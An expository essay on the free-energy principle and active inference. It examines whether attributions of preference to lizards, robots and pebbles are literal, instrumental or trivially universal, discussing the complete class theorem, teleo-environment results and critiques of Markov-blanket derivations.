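# Free-energy attributions of preference: literal, instrumental or trivially universal

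## What does the free-energy principle say a system prefers?

The free-energy principle is the claim, in theoretical neuroscience and biology, that one can describe a system that persists apart from its surroundings as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it about twenty years ago as a theory of the brain. Friston and others have since extended it to cells, whole organisms, robots and, on some readings, everything that lasts long enough to count as a thing. Active inference is the family of models of perception and action based on the principle.

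Free energy, roughly, measures how poorly a system's sensory input fits a probabilistic model of where such input comes from. A system can improve the fit by revising its estimate of what is out there, or by acting to make the input match the model. Preferences come in when the system acts. If the model gives a high probability to being warm, acting to fit the model means getting warm, and people who work with these models call that expectation of warmth a preference.

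Researchers who use the free-energy principle attribute preferences to people, rats, bacteria and software, but they disagree about what these attributions mean. A bacterium that swims towards sugar may literally have a preference for sugar. Or "it prefers sugar" may be a useful summary of how it moves. Or the phrase may be empty, because some preference would have fitted whatever the bacterium did. All three views have defenders, and understanding why takes a little mathematics.

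### Surprise, free energy and the Markov blanket

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston explains that a generative model is a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes, p(o, s), where o is the observation and s is the hidden state of the world. This is the product of a prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each hidden state before any observation, and a likelihood, p(o | s), which gives the probability of each observation in each state.

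Suppose a lizard lies either in the sun or in the shade, and its skin is either warm or cold. Its generative model gives sun a prior probability of 0.9, and gives warmth a probability of 0.95 in the sun and 0.45 in the shade. The overall probability of warmth is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9, and the probability of cold is 0.1.

The surprise of an observation is the negative natural logarithm of its probability under the model, −ln p(o), measured in nats. Warmth has a surprise of 0.105 nats and cold has a surprise of 2.303 nats. Surprise in this sense does not mean being startled, and *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) uses "surprisal" instead to prevent that confusion.

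To compute surprise one has to add up every hidden state that could have produced the observation. With two states that is easy, but in any realistic model there are far too many. Variational free energy, F, is the way round this. One introduces a second distribution, q(s), as a working guess about the hidden state, and defines

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

The first term is the surprise. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures the mismatch between the guess and the correct answer that Bayes' rule would give. A divergence is never negative, so F cannot fall below the surprise. F can be computed without knowing the surprise, because it equals the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s), and both of those terms are available.

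If the lizard's skin turns cold, the probability that the lizard is in the sun should drop from 0.9 to 0.45 by Bayes' rule. If the guess stays at 0.9, the divergence is 0.453 nats and the free energy is 2.756. Correcting the guess lowers the free energy to 2.303. Further inference can't lower it any more, because what remains is the surprise of the cold itself. Only a different observation can, and if the lizard moves and its skin warms up, the free energy can fall to 0.105.

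All this presupposes a line between the system and everything else. The principle draws this line using a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside it statistically independent of what is outside. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard example of skin. Once the complete state of the skin is known, learning about the weather reveals nothing more about the organs beneath. In the free-energy literature, the blanket consists of sensory states, which carry the influence of the outside inwards, and active states, which carry the influence of the inside outwards. For a bacillus, Da Costa and colleagues treat the cell membrane as the sensory states and filaments of the cell's internal skeleton as the active states. Whether a blanket is a boundary in the world or a feature of someone's statistical model is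 disputed, as Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*.

### How a probability becomes a preference

Ordinary decision theory represents how likely an outcome is separately from how good it is. Active inference represents how good outcomes are with a probability distribution too, called a prior preference, in which more probable outcomes count as more preferred. If this distribution gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1, a system that acts to minimise surprise will act as though it wanted warmth, because warmth has a surprise of 0.105 nats and cold 2.303. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as building an optimism bias into the model, and they define a preference as "simply something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards".

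In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) set the prior probability of an outcome equal to a normalised exponential of its utility. Utility is therefore the logarithm of the probability plus an arbitrary constant, so only differences in utility matter. The lizard's preference for warmth over cold has a strength of ln 9, or 2.197 nats, and raising the prior probability of warmth to 0.99 would increase that to 4.595. Reward is treated as another kind of observation, and how rewarding it is depends on the creature rather than on the environment.

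*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how an expectation can move a limb with a simulation of handwriting. The simulated arm had a generative model in which a series of points attracts the finger, one after another. No such points existed, and the arm's joints obeyed Newtonian mechanics. The model predicted what the joints would register if the points were pulling the finger, and the simulation applied forces at the joints to cancel the difference between predicted and actual sensation. The arm traced loops that look like a string of j's and a's, so the model successfully guided its movement even though it misdescribed the arm's surroundings.

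That example also shows a difficulty with using a single probability as both forecast and target, since the two can differ. A lizard in November should expect cold but still seek warmth. Models that plan ahead therefore keep two distributions. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026), the agent's predictive model of what will happen under each course of action is multiplied by a separate "preference prior" over future states.

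### From preferences to choices

A policy, in this literature, is a sequence of actions. To choose among policies an active inference agent scores each one by its expected free energy, G, the sum of two terms:

G = D[predicted outcomes ‖ preferred outcomes] + average uncertainty of outcomes given states

The first term is called risk. It is the divergence between the outcomes that the agent predicts under the policy and the outcomes in its prior preference. The second is ambiguity, which is high when the policy leads to places where observations reveal little about the state of the world, such as a dark room. (Some authors compute risk over hidden states instead of outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues convert between the two by assuming that a further divergence is close to zero.)

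Give the lizard two policies, each of which settles for certain where it will lie, and keep the probabilities from before.

| Policy | Chance of warmth | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the sunny rock | 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.199 | 0.215 |
| Stay in the shade | 0.45 | 0.626 | 0.688 | 1.314 |

The figures are in nats and rounded. The sunny rock is better on both counts because it brings outcomes closer to the preferred ones and gives a more dependable reading.

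The probability of choosing a policy with score G is proportional to exp(−γG), where the precision γ sets how strictly choice follows the scores. The two policies here differ by 1.099 nats, or ln 3, so at a precision of 1 the odds are three to one and the lizard goes to the rock with probability 0.75. At a precision of 2 the probability is 0.9, and at 4 it is 0.988. At a precision of 0 it is 0.5, however much the lizard prefers warmth. Sajid and colleagues write the same rule with a temperature, which is one divided by the precision. Da Costa and colleagues link precision to an agent's confidence in its plans and, in the brain, to the firing of dopamine neurons. Fuller versions of the rule add a prior over policies, which represents habit and makes some actions likely whatever their expected consequences.

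On this scheme, as Sajid and colleagues point out, the agent aims to match a distribution, which means spending some time in the less preferred states too. This differs from wanting as much as possible of the best thing. Suppose every place gave an unmistakable reading, so that ambiguity was zero. A policy certain to bring warmth would then have a risk of 0.105 nats. One that brought warmth nine times in ten would match the preferred distribution and have a risk of zero, so the agent would favour it.

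A modeller must also decide how to represent having no preference. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats having no preference about a variable as preferring whatever one predicts will happen, which sets the risk for that variable to zero. A flat preference distribution, with warmth and cold at 0.5 each, instead makes risk lowest for the policy whose outcomes are hardest to predict. Friston and colleagues interpret this tendency as keeping one's options open.

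Such an agent also pursues some things that are not among its preferences. One can write expected free energy as an expected cost, which depends on preferred outcomes, minus an expected gain in information, which does not. Sajid and colleagues tested agents in FrozenLake, a small grid game in which an agent has to cross ice to a goal without falling into holes. With the reward signal removed, their active inference agent still explored to learn about its surroundings. An agent running Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did not, though a Bayesian reinforcement learner behaved much like the active inference agent. An observer who explained every move by a preference for some outcome would misinterpret the two agents that explored.

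### Two sources of preferences

The 0.9 is so far unexplained. The literature contains two quite different accounts of where such a number comes from, and papers often conflate them.

One account derives a system's preferences from its physics. If we followed a system for a very long time as random fluctuations pushed it about, we could record how often it occupied each of its possible states. If the resulting distribution stops changing, it is the system's steady-state density. Only the distribution has to be steady, as *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) points out. A lizard that moves between sun and shade all day may still have a steady density. Friston and colleagues show that, for systems with such a density, the average motion has one component that moves towards more probable states and another that circles among states of equal probability. After a disturbance, the system tends to return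 to the states it usually occupies. This looks like the pursuit of a goal, and Da Costa and colleagues call the density to which the system returns "the agent's preferences". *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) likewise identifies the generative model with the steady-state density over the blanket and the world outside it. Where the derivation applies, then, the states a system prefers are the ones it occupies most often, but how widely it applies is a separate question.

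The other account comes from modelling practice. Someone who builds an active inference agent has to give it a distribution over outcomes, conventionally called C, and can choose whatever distribution the task requires. *Normative active inference* (2025), a simulation study on AI governance, takes this approach. Its agent infers where it is, computes the expected free energy of each policy under C, and converts the results into choice probabilities. For living things, the modeller may have biological grounds for choosing C. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that humans are born with a prior preference for a body temperature of around 37 °C, which they model as too firmly fixed for experience to revise. A modeller can also let an agent learn C from the outcomes it reaches. Sajid and colleagues did this in FrozenLake, and they note that an agent may then settle into a niche that would count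 as minimising reward in reinforcement learning. Finally, a researcher can model a real person by adjusting C until the agent's simulated choices fit the person's recorded ones.

The difference shows when a system cannot reach the outcomes it is modelled as preferring. A robot trapped in a cold cellar may have a preference distribution, C, that gives warmth a probability of 0.9. Every policy then has a high expected free energy, and the robot keeps choosing the least bad one. In the modeller's sense, it has a preference that will never be satisfied. But its steady-state density in the cellar puts nearly all the probability on cold, so on the physical account the same robot prefers to be cold. A steady-state preference cannot go unmet in the long run, because it is defined by the states the system occupies in the long run. The conflict is harder to see with a lizard, which would die in the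 cellar and leave no steady state. Survival requires the two kinds of preference to agree about body temperature, so this favourite example in the field is a poor guide to preferences whose frustration is not fatal.

Da Costa and colleagues use both senses in one article, the steady-state density when they introduce the principle and the built-in 37 °C when they discuss learning. De Vries separates them, distinguishing in a footnote between the steady-state density of agent and environment together, the part of that density that concerns the agent's own states, and the agent's generative model of its environment. The preference prior is then an explicit assumption about what the agent believes and does not follow from the physics. This approach is cleaner, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped to derive preferences from the bare fact of existence, because a theorem about steady-state densities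 does not by itself imply anything about C.

### A principle, its models and four verdicts

A claim about preferences becomes testable when someone commits to a particular generative model for a particular system. Friston and colleagues call the free-energy principle itself "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, from which one can derive the path of a ball but which no throw of a ball could refute. They allow that one might test whether the principle's assumptions hold for a given class of things. Da Costa and colleagues distinguish active inference as a principle from active inference as a "process theory", a hypothesis about the computations that a brain carries out.

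The claim that the lizard minimises free energy under some model is compatible with almost anything it might do. The more specific claim that it has the model given above, with warmth at 0.9 and a precision of 2, implies that it will choose the sunny rock nine times in ten, so an experimenter who counts six in ten has evidence against that claim.

Suppose the count does come out at nine in ten. There is still disagreement over what one has learned about the lizard.

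On the literal reading, the lizard itself has the preference, meaning that the distribution is in some way in the animal and the animal uses it. The realist reading is weaker. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, hold that a model can simplify and distort its target and still be approximately true of it. On their view, "the lizard prefers warmth" may describe something real about the lizard even if nothing in it corresponds to the figure 0.9.

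On the instrumental reading, the preference is a tool for predicting and explaining what the lizard does, and it need not correspond to anything in the lizard. Some of the principle's defenders are content with this. *The empire strikes back* (2021), a reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, presents the principle as a piece of physics that leaves its users free to be instrumentalists about scientific models. Friston says that the brain looks "as if" it were making inferences, by which he means a mathematical equivalence that is open to several interpretations.

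Critics who call the attribution trivial argue that it rules nothing out. They start from the fact, which Da Costa and colleagues mention as a strength of the framework, that one can recast any optimising scheme as minimising surprise by declaring the optimal values to be the agent's preferences. If the lizard had spent nine days in ten cold under a stone, one could have swapped the two numbers and said that it preferred the cold.

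## Can any behaviour be made to look optimal by choosing the right prior?

Swapping two numbers after the fact is a crude way to make a preference fit, but researchers who use the free-energy principle often cite a theorem that seems to justify doing so. As usually cited, the complete class theorem implies that whatever a person, animal or machine does, some prior belief makes that behaviour optimal. This version can be used both to defend describing anything in terms of beliefs and to argue that such descriptions are empty. The original theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, is much narrower.

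### What Wald proved

Wald studied how a statistician should choose a method before seeing any data. The statistician knows how likely each observation is in each possible state of the world, but not which state is the true one. A loss function, which Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, called a weight function, measures how bad each decision is in each state. A decision rule assigns a decision to every possible observation, sometimes partly at random.

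The risk of a rule in a given state is the rule's average loss if that state is the true one. (This differs from the risk in expected free energy.) One rule dominates another when its risk is no larger in any state and is smaller in at least one. A rule that no other rule dominates is admissible. Someone with a prior over the states can average a rule's risks, weighting each by the prior probability of its state. A rule with the lowest possible average is Bayes optimal for that prior, or a Bayes rule for short.

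According to the theorem, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. The usual proviso, given in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021), is that the problem must satisfy strong assumptions of compactness and continuity. The class of Bayes rules is then "complete", meaning that each rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it, so a statistician loses nothing by ignoring the rest. The converse can fail, because a rule can be Bayes optimal for a prior that gives some state zero probability and still do needlessly badly in that state.

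The assumptions matter mostly when there are infinitely many states. Suppose we have a single observation from a normal distribution with a variance of one, and we want to estimate the mean, which could be any real number, under squared-error loss. Reporting the observation itself is an admissible rule, but no probability distribution over the mean makes it optimal. It is only the limit of Bayes rules as the prior spreads out, which is why statements of the theorem often allow for limits. Wald used this family of distributions as an example of a problem that is not compact, and obtained the main results of his theory without compactness when the data are discrete. *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems With Finite Sample Spaces* (Brown, 1981) covers most estimation problems in which the data can take only finitely many values. Brown's method finds the Bayes rules for a modified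 version of the problem at each of a series of steps.

These theorems hold the loss and the likelihood fixed and vary only the prior. They also promise nothing to a rule that is inadmissible.

### A signal that is right four times in five

Suppose a lizard must choose between the east and west faces of a boulder before it can see which one the morning sun will hit. A glow in the sky indicates the correct face 80% of the time, whichever face that is. A wrong choice has a loss of 1 and a right choice a loss of 0. The lizard has four possible deterministic rules for choosing a face based on the glow.

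| Rule | Risk if the sun is east | Risk if the sun is west | Priors for east that make it optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always go east | 0 | 1 | 0.8 and above |
| Always go west | 1 | 0 | 0.2 and below |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |

If the lizard's prior probability for east is p, the average risks of the four rules, in the order of the table, are 0.2, 1 − p, p and 0.8. At a prior of 0.9, the lizard should go east even when the glow points west, because by Bayes' rule the probability of east given that glow is still 0.69.

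Whether the state is east or west, doing the opposite of what the signal indicates is worse than following it. Doing the opposite is therefore worse on average under any prior over the two states, so no prior can make it optimal.

The idea of the proof can be seen by plotting each rule as a point, with its risk under an eastern sun on the horizontal axis and its risk under a western sun on the vertical axis. The four rules are the corners of a diamond, and rules that choose among them by chance fill in the middle. If a rule is admissible, the diamond does not overlap the region of points that would improve on it. Both regions are convex, so a straight line can pass between them, and its slope gives the odds of a prior for which the rule is optimal. Following the signal is the lower left corner, where such lines can have odds from one to four up to four to one, which correspond to priors from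 0.2 to 0.8. Doing the opposite is the upper right corner, where part of the diamond lies below any such line, so no prior makes that rule optimal.

With more states, the line becomes a hyperplane. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) uses a version of this argument to show that, when the set of states is compact and the risks are continuous, the Bayes rules are exactly the "extended admissible" ones. A rule is extended admissible if no other rule beats it by some fixed margin in every state.

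The contrary lizard's behaviour can still be made to look optimal. One could swap the loss, so that the lizard gains by ending up on the cold face. Or one could keep the loss and suppose that the lizard takes the signal to be right only 20% of the time, so that a glow in the east is evidence for the west. Either change makes doing the opposite optimal for priors between 0.2 and 0.8, but alters something that Wald held fixed.

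A modeller can disguise the change to the likelihood by adding states. For example, they could add states in which the glow is systematically inverted. In those states, doing the opposite of what the signal indicates has a risk of 0.2 and following it has a risk of 0.8, so neither rule dominates the other any more. If the sun is equally likely to be on either face, doing the opposite becomes the best rule once the prior probability of inversion exceeds one half. Whether a rule is admissible therefore depends on which states the modeller includes, and a modeller who may add states after watching the lizard can make many rules admissible.

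### How the theorem lost its conditions

Researchers in the free-energy literature have restated the theorem many times, under varying conditions. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) give two versions in *Observing the Observer (I)*, an article about inferring people's beliefs and goals from their responses in an experiment. They claim optimality for "any admissible decision rule" in the introduction and for "any given policy or decision-rule" in the methods section. In both versions, the loss is found together with the prior, so the word "admissible" excludes almost nothing. A rule that is inadmissible under one loss may be excellent under another, and the contrary lizard's rule becomes admissible once we change its loss. Daunizeau and colleagues add that the pair of prior and loss that fits is never unique, which makes it harder to recover beliefs and preferences from data.

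*What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) keeps "admissible" and likewise leaves both the prior and the cost function open. Other versions fix the loss again but drop admissibility. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) states that "for any pair of behaviours and preferences" some priors make the behaviour Bayes optimal, and Friston's review *Computational psychiatry* (2022) makes the same claim about behaviours and reward functions. This is false if "priors" means what it meant for Wald. A lizard that prefers the sunny face and does the opposite of what the signal indicates is a counterexample. The claim becomes true of that lizard only if its priors include its beliefs about how the signal works.

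Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, state that an admissible rule is optimal under "some generative model with prior beliefs", and a generative model includes a likelihood. They conclude from the theorem that "any neural network minimising a cost function" can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference. This condition excludes networks that cycle for ever, for instance, because a network that steadily reduces a single cost function cannot do so. Isomura and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem leaves the form of the generative model unspecified. They spend the rest of the article constructing one for a particular class of networks, and their results about those networks come from that construction.

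*The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* (2023), an article on psychotherapy, contains the loosest version of the claim. It asserts that for any behaviour there is a prior belief that makes it Bayes optimal, without mentioning a loss function or admissibility.

The difference matters in psychiatry. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, argue that people with addictions may be reasoning perfectly well from unusual assumptions. They cite complete class theorems for the view that "broken" inference can always be redescribed, at least mathematically, as sound inference from aberrant priors. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (2014) treats the same flexibility as a problem. Some behaviour surely does come from broken inference, and the article suggests drug-induced psychosis and dementia as likely cases, but a suitable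 choice of priors and utilities would make that behaviour optimal too. The contrary lizard might believe that the glow misleads, or it might have crossed nerves, and the theorems' guarantee that the first description is available is no reason to believe it.

Friston concedes in *Computational psychiatry* that one could read the theorem as licensing Bayesian "just so" stories. His practical reply is that if some set of priors reproduces each patient's choices, clinicians can characterise patients by their priors and try to infer those priors from behaviour or brain activity. This is a reasonable defence of a method for summarising patients, but it leaves open whether a given patient has the beliefs attributed to them.

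### When the loss becomes part of the prior

The looser wordings seem less strange inside active inference, where a prior has a larger role than it had for Wald. Friston and colleagues show in *What is value* how a prior can replace a cost function. They begin with an ordinary control problem, in which an agent collects rewards as it moves from state to state and the best policy collects the most. They then give the agent a generative model whose prior puts all its weight on the state transitions that the best policy would produce. The agent expects those transitions and chooses the actions whose sensory results will surprise it least. It therefore acts as the best policy prescribes, although its model contains no rewards.

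When Da Costa and colleagues write that systems at steady state will appear Bayes optimal, they mean optimal with respect to a particular loss, the agent's surprise, which is the negative log evidence for its own generative model. Wald's statistician knows the loss before asking which prior would justify a rule, whereas in active inference, changing the model also changes the loss used to assess the behaviour.

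The lizard at the boulder shows how much freedom this adds. If a right guess brings warmth and a wrong guess brings cold, and the lizard has the same prior preference as before (0.9 for warmth and 0.1 for cold), then average surprise ranks the four rules exactly as the original loss did. If we swap the two probabilities, doing the opposite of the signal becomes the best rule. In active inference terms, we have found a prior that makes this behaviour optimal, whereas in Wald's terms we have kept the prior and changed the loss. "Some prior" can now refer to the probabilities of the states, the reliability of the signal or the value of the outcomes, and if we can choose all three freely, we can make any behaviour optimal.

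Priors can even specify behaviour that no value function could. Friston and colleagues explain that a value function defined on states can account for movement towards better states but not for movement that circulates, as walking and writing both do. This extra flexibility is useful for building robots, but it is a reason for caution for anyone who wants to know what an attribution of preference rules out.

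Friston and colleagues argue that reward-based theories are circular, because they explain behaviour as maximising value but define value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. To avoid this, they propose that slower processes such as learning, development and natural selection shape the priors. That helps if we can work out what those processes would favour without first looking at the behaviour we want to explain, which is not the case when a prior is copied from a policy we already know.

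Another model in the same article does better. In the mountain car problem, a standard exercise in control theory, a car has to park partway up a hill that is too steep for its engine. It must first drive away from its goal, up the opposite slope, to gain momentum. Friston and colleagues divide the car's possible positions and velocities into 1,024 states. They give the agent a prior belief that it will end at rest in the parking place, and a model of how the car moves. The prior specifies only the destination, so the agent has to infer the detour.

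### Two recipes that always work

If the aim is only to find some description that fits, one quicker way is to make the loss constant. If every guess gives the lizard the same loss, all rules have the same risk, so every rule, including the contrary lizard's, is Bayes optimal for every prior.

Another way to make any behaviour look optimal is to put all the prior's weight on whatever happened. Suppose a lizard chooses between sun and shade once a day for ten days. There are 1,024 possible records, and for each we can write a model that gives that exact sequence a probability of one. The observed choices then have zero surprise, and any other choice would have been infinitely surprising. The model fits perfectly, but it is as long as the record it describes, and it could be extended to predict either sun or shade on the eleventh day.

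In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a set of theorems about what such methods can achieve. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The paper represents a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after every possible history of sensor readings and actions. It assumes that an observer knows the whole policy, including what the system would do in circumstances that never arise, so the results do not depend on a shortage of data.

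The observer then pairs the policy with an imagined environment, called a teleo-environment, which need not resemble the system's real surroundings. The teleo-environment takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also signals success or no success, but the system does not receive this signal. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to produce success at least once. If the system's policy is optimal, the observer may treat the system as if it believed it lived in that environment and wanted that success.

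Every system has at least one description of this kind. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues define a "doom" environment in which every policy has zero probability of success. All policies therefore tie for best, as they do under a constant loss.

A stricter criterion would require a teleo-environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues construct such an environment for any deterministic policy. As long as the system does exactly what the policy prescribes, the environment sends random sensor readings and gives a 3/4 chance of success at each step. After a single departure, it becomes the doom environment. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that departs at the first step has had one chance and fails with probability 1/4, and one that departs at the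 third has had three chances and fails with probability 1/64. Any departure, however late, lowers the probability of success, so the policy is uniquely optimal.

No such test exists for a policy that involves chance. A random policy can be treated as a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do as well as the mixture. The systems that some teleo-environment uniquely specifies are therefore exactly the deterministic ones. Passing the test has little to do with having goals, since a toy car that always turns left passes and a lizard that picks the sunny rock three times in four does not.

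Nor does it help to insist that the attributed beliefs respond sensibly to evidence. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a teleo-environment fits a policy now, an updated version of it will fit whatever the policy becomes after further experience. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it also assumes success has not yet occurred. (If success has occurred, nothing the system does can matter any more, so an optimal system acts as though it had not.)

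Limits on the system's abilities make more difference. McGregor and colleagues consider a driver with no memory who must take the second of a series of identical motorway exits. The probability of success is the probability of passing an exit multiplied by the probability of taking one. This is highest, at 1/4, when the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit. That random policy is the only optimal one for a driver without memory, and the result about consistent updating no longer holds. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits of this kind may help to separate good attributions from bad ones, but they have only begun to work this out.

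### Why a guaranteed fit does not make every fit empty

McGregor and colleagues describe their result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It is an obstacle to detecting agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. They do not conclude that talk of goals and beliefs is worthless. One can always attribute to a system the belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail, but they doubt that this will often be a fruitful explanation of a real agent. They also note that work on the free-energy principle tends to look for a single belief state tied to a system's actual or typical environment, whereas they allow every imaginable environment. A theory with that restriction might exclude descriptions that theirs allows.

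Not every description of a system is trivial, even though every system has a trivial one. Some polynomial with ten coefficients will pass through any ten points with different horizontal positions, but we still learn something about the points if they lie on a straight line. How informative a description is depends on how much the modeller fixed in advance. In the experiment that Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe, people could accept an offer of between 9 and 35 pence or wait for one of 80 pence and risk ending up with nothing. The model had a few adjustable quantities for each person, including how strongly they valued one outcome over another and how confident they were in their plans. People with higher estimated confidence took the small offer less often and waited longer. This is weak confirmation of the model, because the confidence estimates came from the same choices. But the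 model could have fitted badly, since a few numbers cannot reproduce every possible pattern of waiting.

A harder test is to vary the reliability of the glow. Suppose the lizard follows the glow when it is right more than 70% of the time and otherwise always goes east. If we hold the original loss fixed and assume that the lizard knows how reliable each signal is, its prior for east must be 0.7. Now suppose the experimenter triples the loss for a wrong guess when the sun is in the west. With the same prior, the lizard should follow any signal that is right more than about 56% of the time, and go west when the signal is worse than that. If it keeps going east, the attribution was wrong, even though some other prior would fit its behaviour.

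## Does the free-energy derivation apply to everything that persists, stones included?

To apply the complete class theorem, one starts from behaviour and looks for a prior that would justify it. The free-energy derivation starts from physics and is meant to find the prior in the system's own dynamics. If it succeeds, it is a much firmer basis for attributing preferences than a prior fitted to behaviour after the fact. It would also attribute preferences to a great many things. Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) is intended as a theory of every "thing" that one can tell apart from its surroundings, which includes pebbles.

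### From random motion to belief

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues begin with the Langevin equation, which physicists use for systems that move partly at random:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x contains all the states of the system and its surroundings, f is the flow (how the states would change without randomness), and ω represents random fluctuations with a variance of 2Γ per unit of time.

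Suppose a pebble lies in the open air. We can divide the pebble and the air into four parts and measure each part's temperature in degrees above or below its long-run average. Heat passes between neighbouring parts in proportion to the difference between these measurements, and the weather pulls the air back towards its average. Every part receives fluctuations of the same strength (Γ = 1).

| Part | Role in the derivation | Flow |
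|---|---|---|
| Air | External | outer − 2 × air |
| Outer layer | Sensory | air + inner − 2 × outer |
| Inner layer | Active | outer + core − 2 × inner |
| Core | Internal | inner − core |

The next step is to assume a steady-state density, which is a constant solution of the Fokker–Planck equation for how probability drifts and spreads over the possible states. For the pebble it is a normal distribution, and the surprise of any combination of temperatures is, apart from a constant,

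air² + outer² + inner² + ½ core² − air × outer − outer × inner − inner × core

The flow then splits into the downhill and circulating components described earlier. The downhill, or dissipative, part offsets the spreading that the fluctuations cause. In the simplest case, f equals (Q − Γ) times the slope of the surprise, where Γ gives the dissipative part and the matrix Q gives the circulation. For the pebble, Q is zero, so all of its flow is downhill.

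Circulation of this kind does not change the steady-state density. A system that returns straight to its resting point can have the same density as one that spirals around it. The two would then have the same preferences on the physical account.

The formula for the pebble's surprise has no term that multiplies the air's temperature by the core's. So once we know the temperatures of the two layers, the air's temperature gives no further information about the core's, which means the layers form a Markov blanket.

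The derivation then links average internal states to average external ones. Whenever the outer layer is 2 degrees above its average, the core is on average 2 degrees above its own, and the air 1 degree above its own. These proportions hold at every outer-layer temperature, so the air's average deviation is always half the core's.

Finally, Friston and colleagues let the average internal state stand for a probability distribution over external states. For the pebble, this is a normal distribution over air temperatures, centred on half the core's average temperature, with a variance of 0.5. They stipulate that this distribution is the correct one given the sensory states. The divergence term in the free energy is therefore zero, so free energy equals surprise, and one can describe a flow that reduces surprise as one that reduces free energy. When the outer layer warms up, the core's average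 temperature rises, and this counts as updating a belief about the air.

Nothing in these steps requires a nervous system. They also apply equally to the pebble and the air, so if one swapped the internal and external labels, the air would have beliefs about the pebble's core. Friston and colleagues point out that one can make this swap and give the same account of the outside tracking the inside.

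### Gaps in the early proofs

The derivation applies to the pebble without difficulty partly because I-shaped chains of heat exchange are unusually well behaved. Early versions of the derivation claimed to cover far more than such chains. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), Lancelot Da Costa, who has since worked on the mathematics with Friston, recalls coming to see the free-energy principle as a physicist's intuition that still lacked rigorous foundations, despite a decade of considerable progress.

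In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) examined a version of the principle that Friston published in 2013 and compared it with later ones. They found that papers define the blanket differently. Some require sparse coupling, meaning that inside and outside never influence each other directly. Others require inside and outside to be statistically independent at the steady state, given the blanket's values. In his 2019 monograph, Friston claims that sparse coupling implies this independence.

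Biehl and colleagues show that the absence of direct influence between inside and outside doesn't imply that they are independent given the blanket, or vice versa. In one of their counterexamples, four variables influence one another with no direct link between inside and outside, yet a correlation of about 0.15 remains between the two when the blanket is fixed. In another, inside and outside influence each other directly, but the coefficients are tuned so that this correlation is zero.

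In the sparse system, the inside and outside are correlated because influences travel round a loop. The blanket's earlier values affected both, and knowing only its present values does not remove the resulting correlation.

Another counterexample concerns the free energy lemma, the central result of the 2013 version. According to the lemma, the internal states always encode some belief about the outside, and the internal and active states descend that belief's free energy. Biehl and colleagues construct systems that have sparse coupling and independence but no such belief. They also show that when such a belief exists, it can differ from the correct Bayesian answer by any amount. The original proof inferred that the divergence between the two was zero because its slope was zero, but a slope of zero everywhere only makes the divergence constant.

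These objections challenge the claim that physics supplies a system's preferences. As Biehl and colleagues acknowledge, the objections do not apply to models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy.

### What the reply concedes

In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) accept that the early formulations left important conditions unstated. They now restrict the principle to systems in which sparse coupling and independence both hold. They ensure this by adding two further independence conditions, which rule out circulation between the inner pair (internal and active states) and the outer pair (external and sensory states). The counterexamples do not meet these conditions, so they no longer count against the theory.

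That answer works, but it narrows the theory. Biehl and colleagues also examined the strictest set of conditions in the literature, which removes circulation between internal and blanket states and between blanket and external states. The four kinds of state then form a chain, like the layers of the pebble. Sensory states no longer directly influence internal states, nor do active states directly influence external ones, so "sensory" and "active" are doubtful names for them. Friston and colleagues regard the chain as a special case that may be common where influences are short-range, as in a simple cell, and their own formulation allows additional direct links.

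The reply to the counterexamples against the lemma is that the belief depends on the *average* internal state for a given blanket state, which the 2013 article did not specify. This changes what has the belief, because when the pebble's outer layer is at 2 degrees, the core's actual temperature varies around its average with a standard deviation of about 1.4 degrees, but the attributed belief stays the same. Biehl and colleagues had anticipated this reply and doubted that the internal states could still be said to encode the belief, since the blanket alone determines it and the internal states predict the outside no better than the blanket does.

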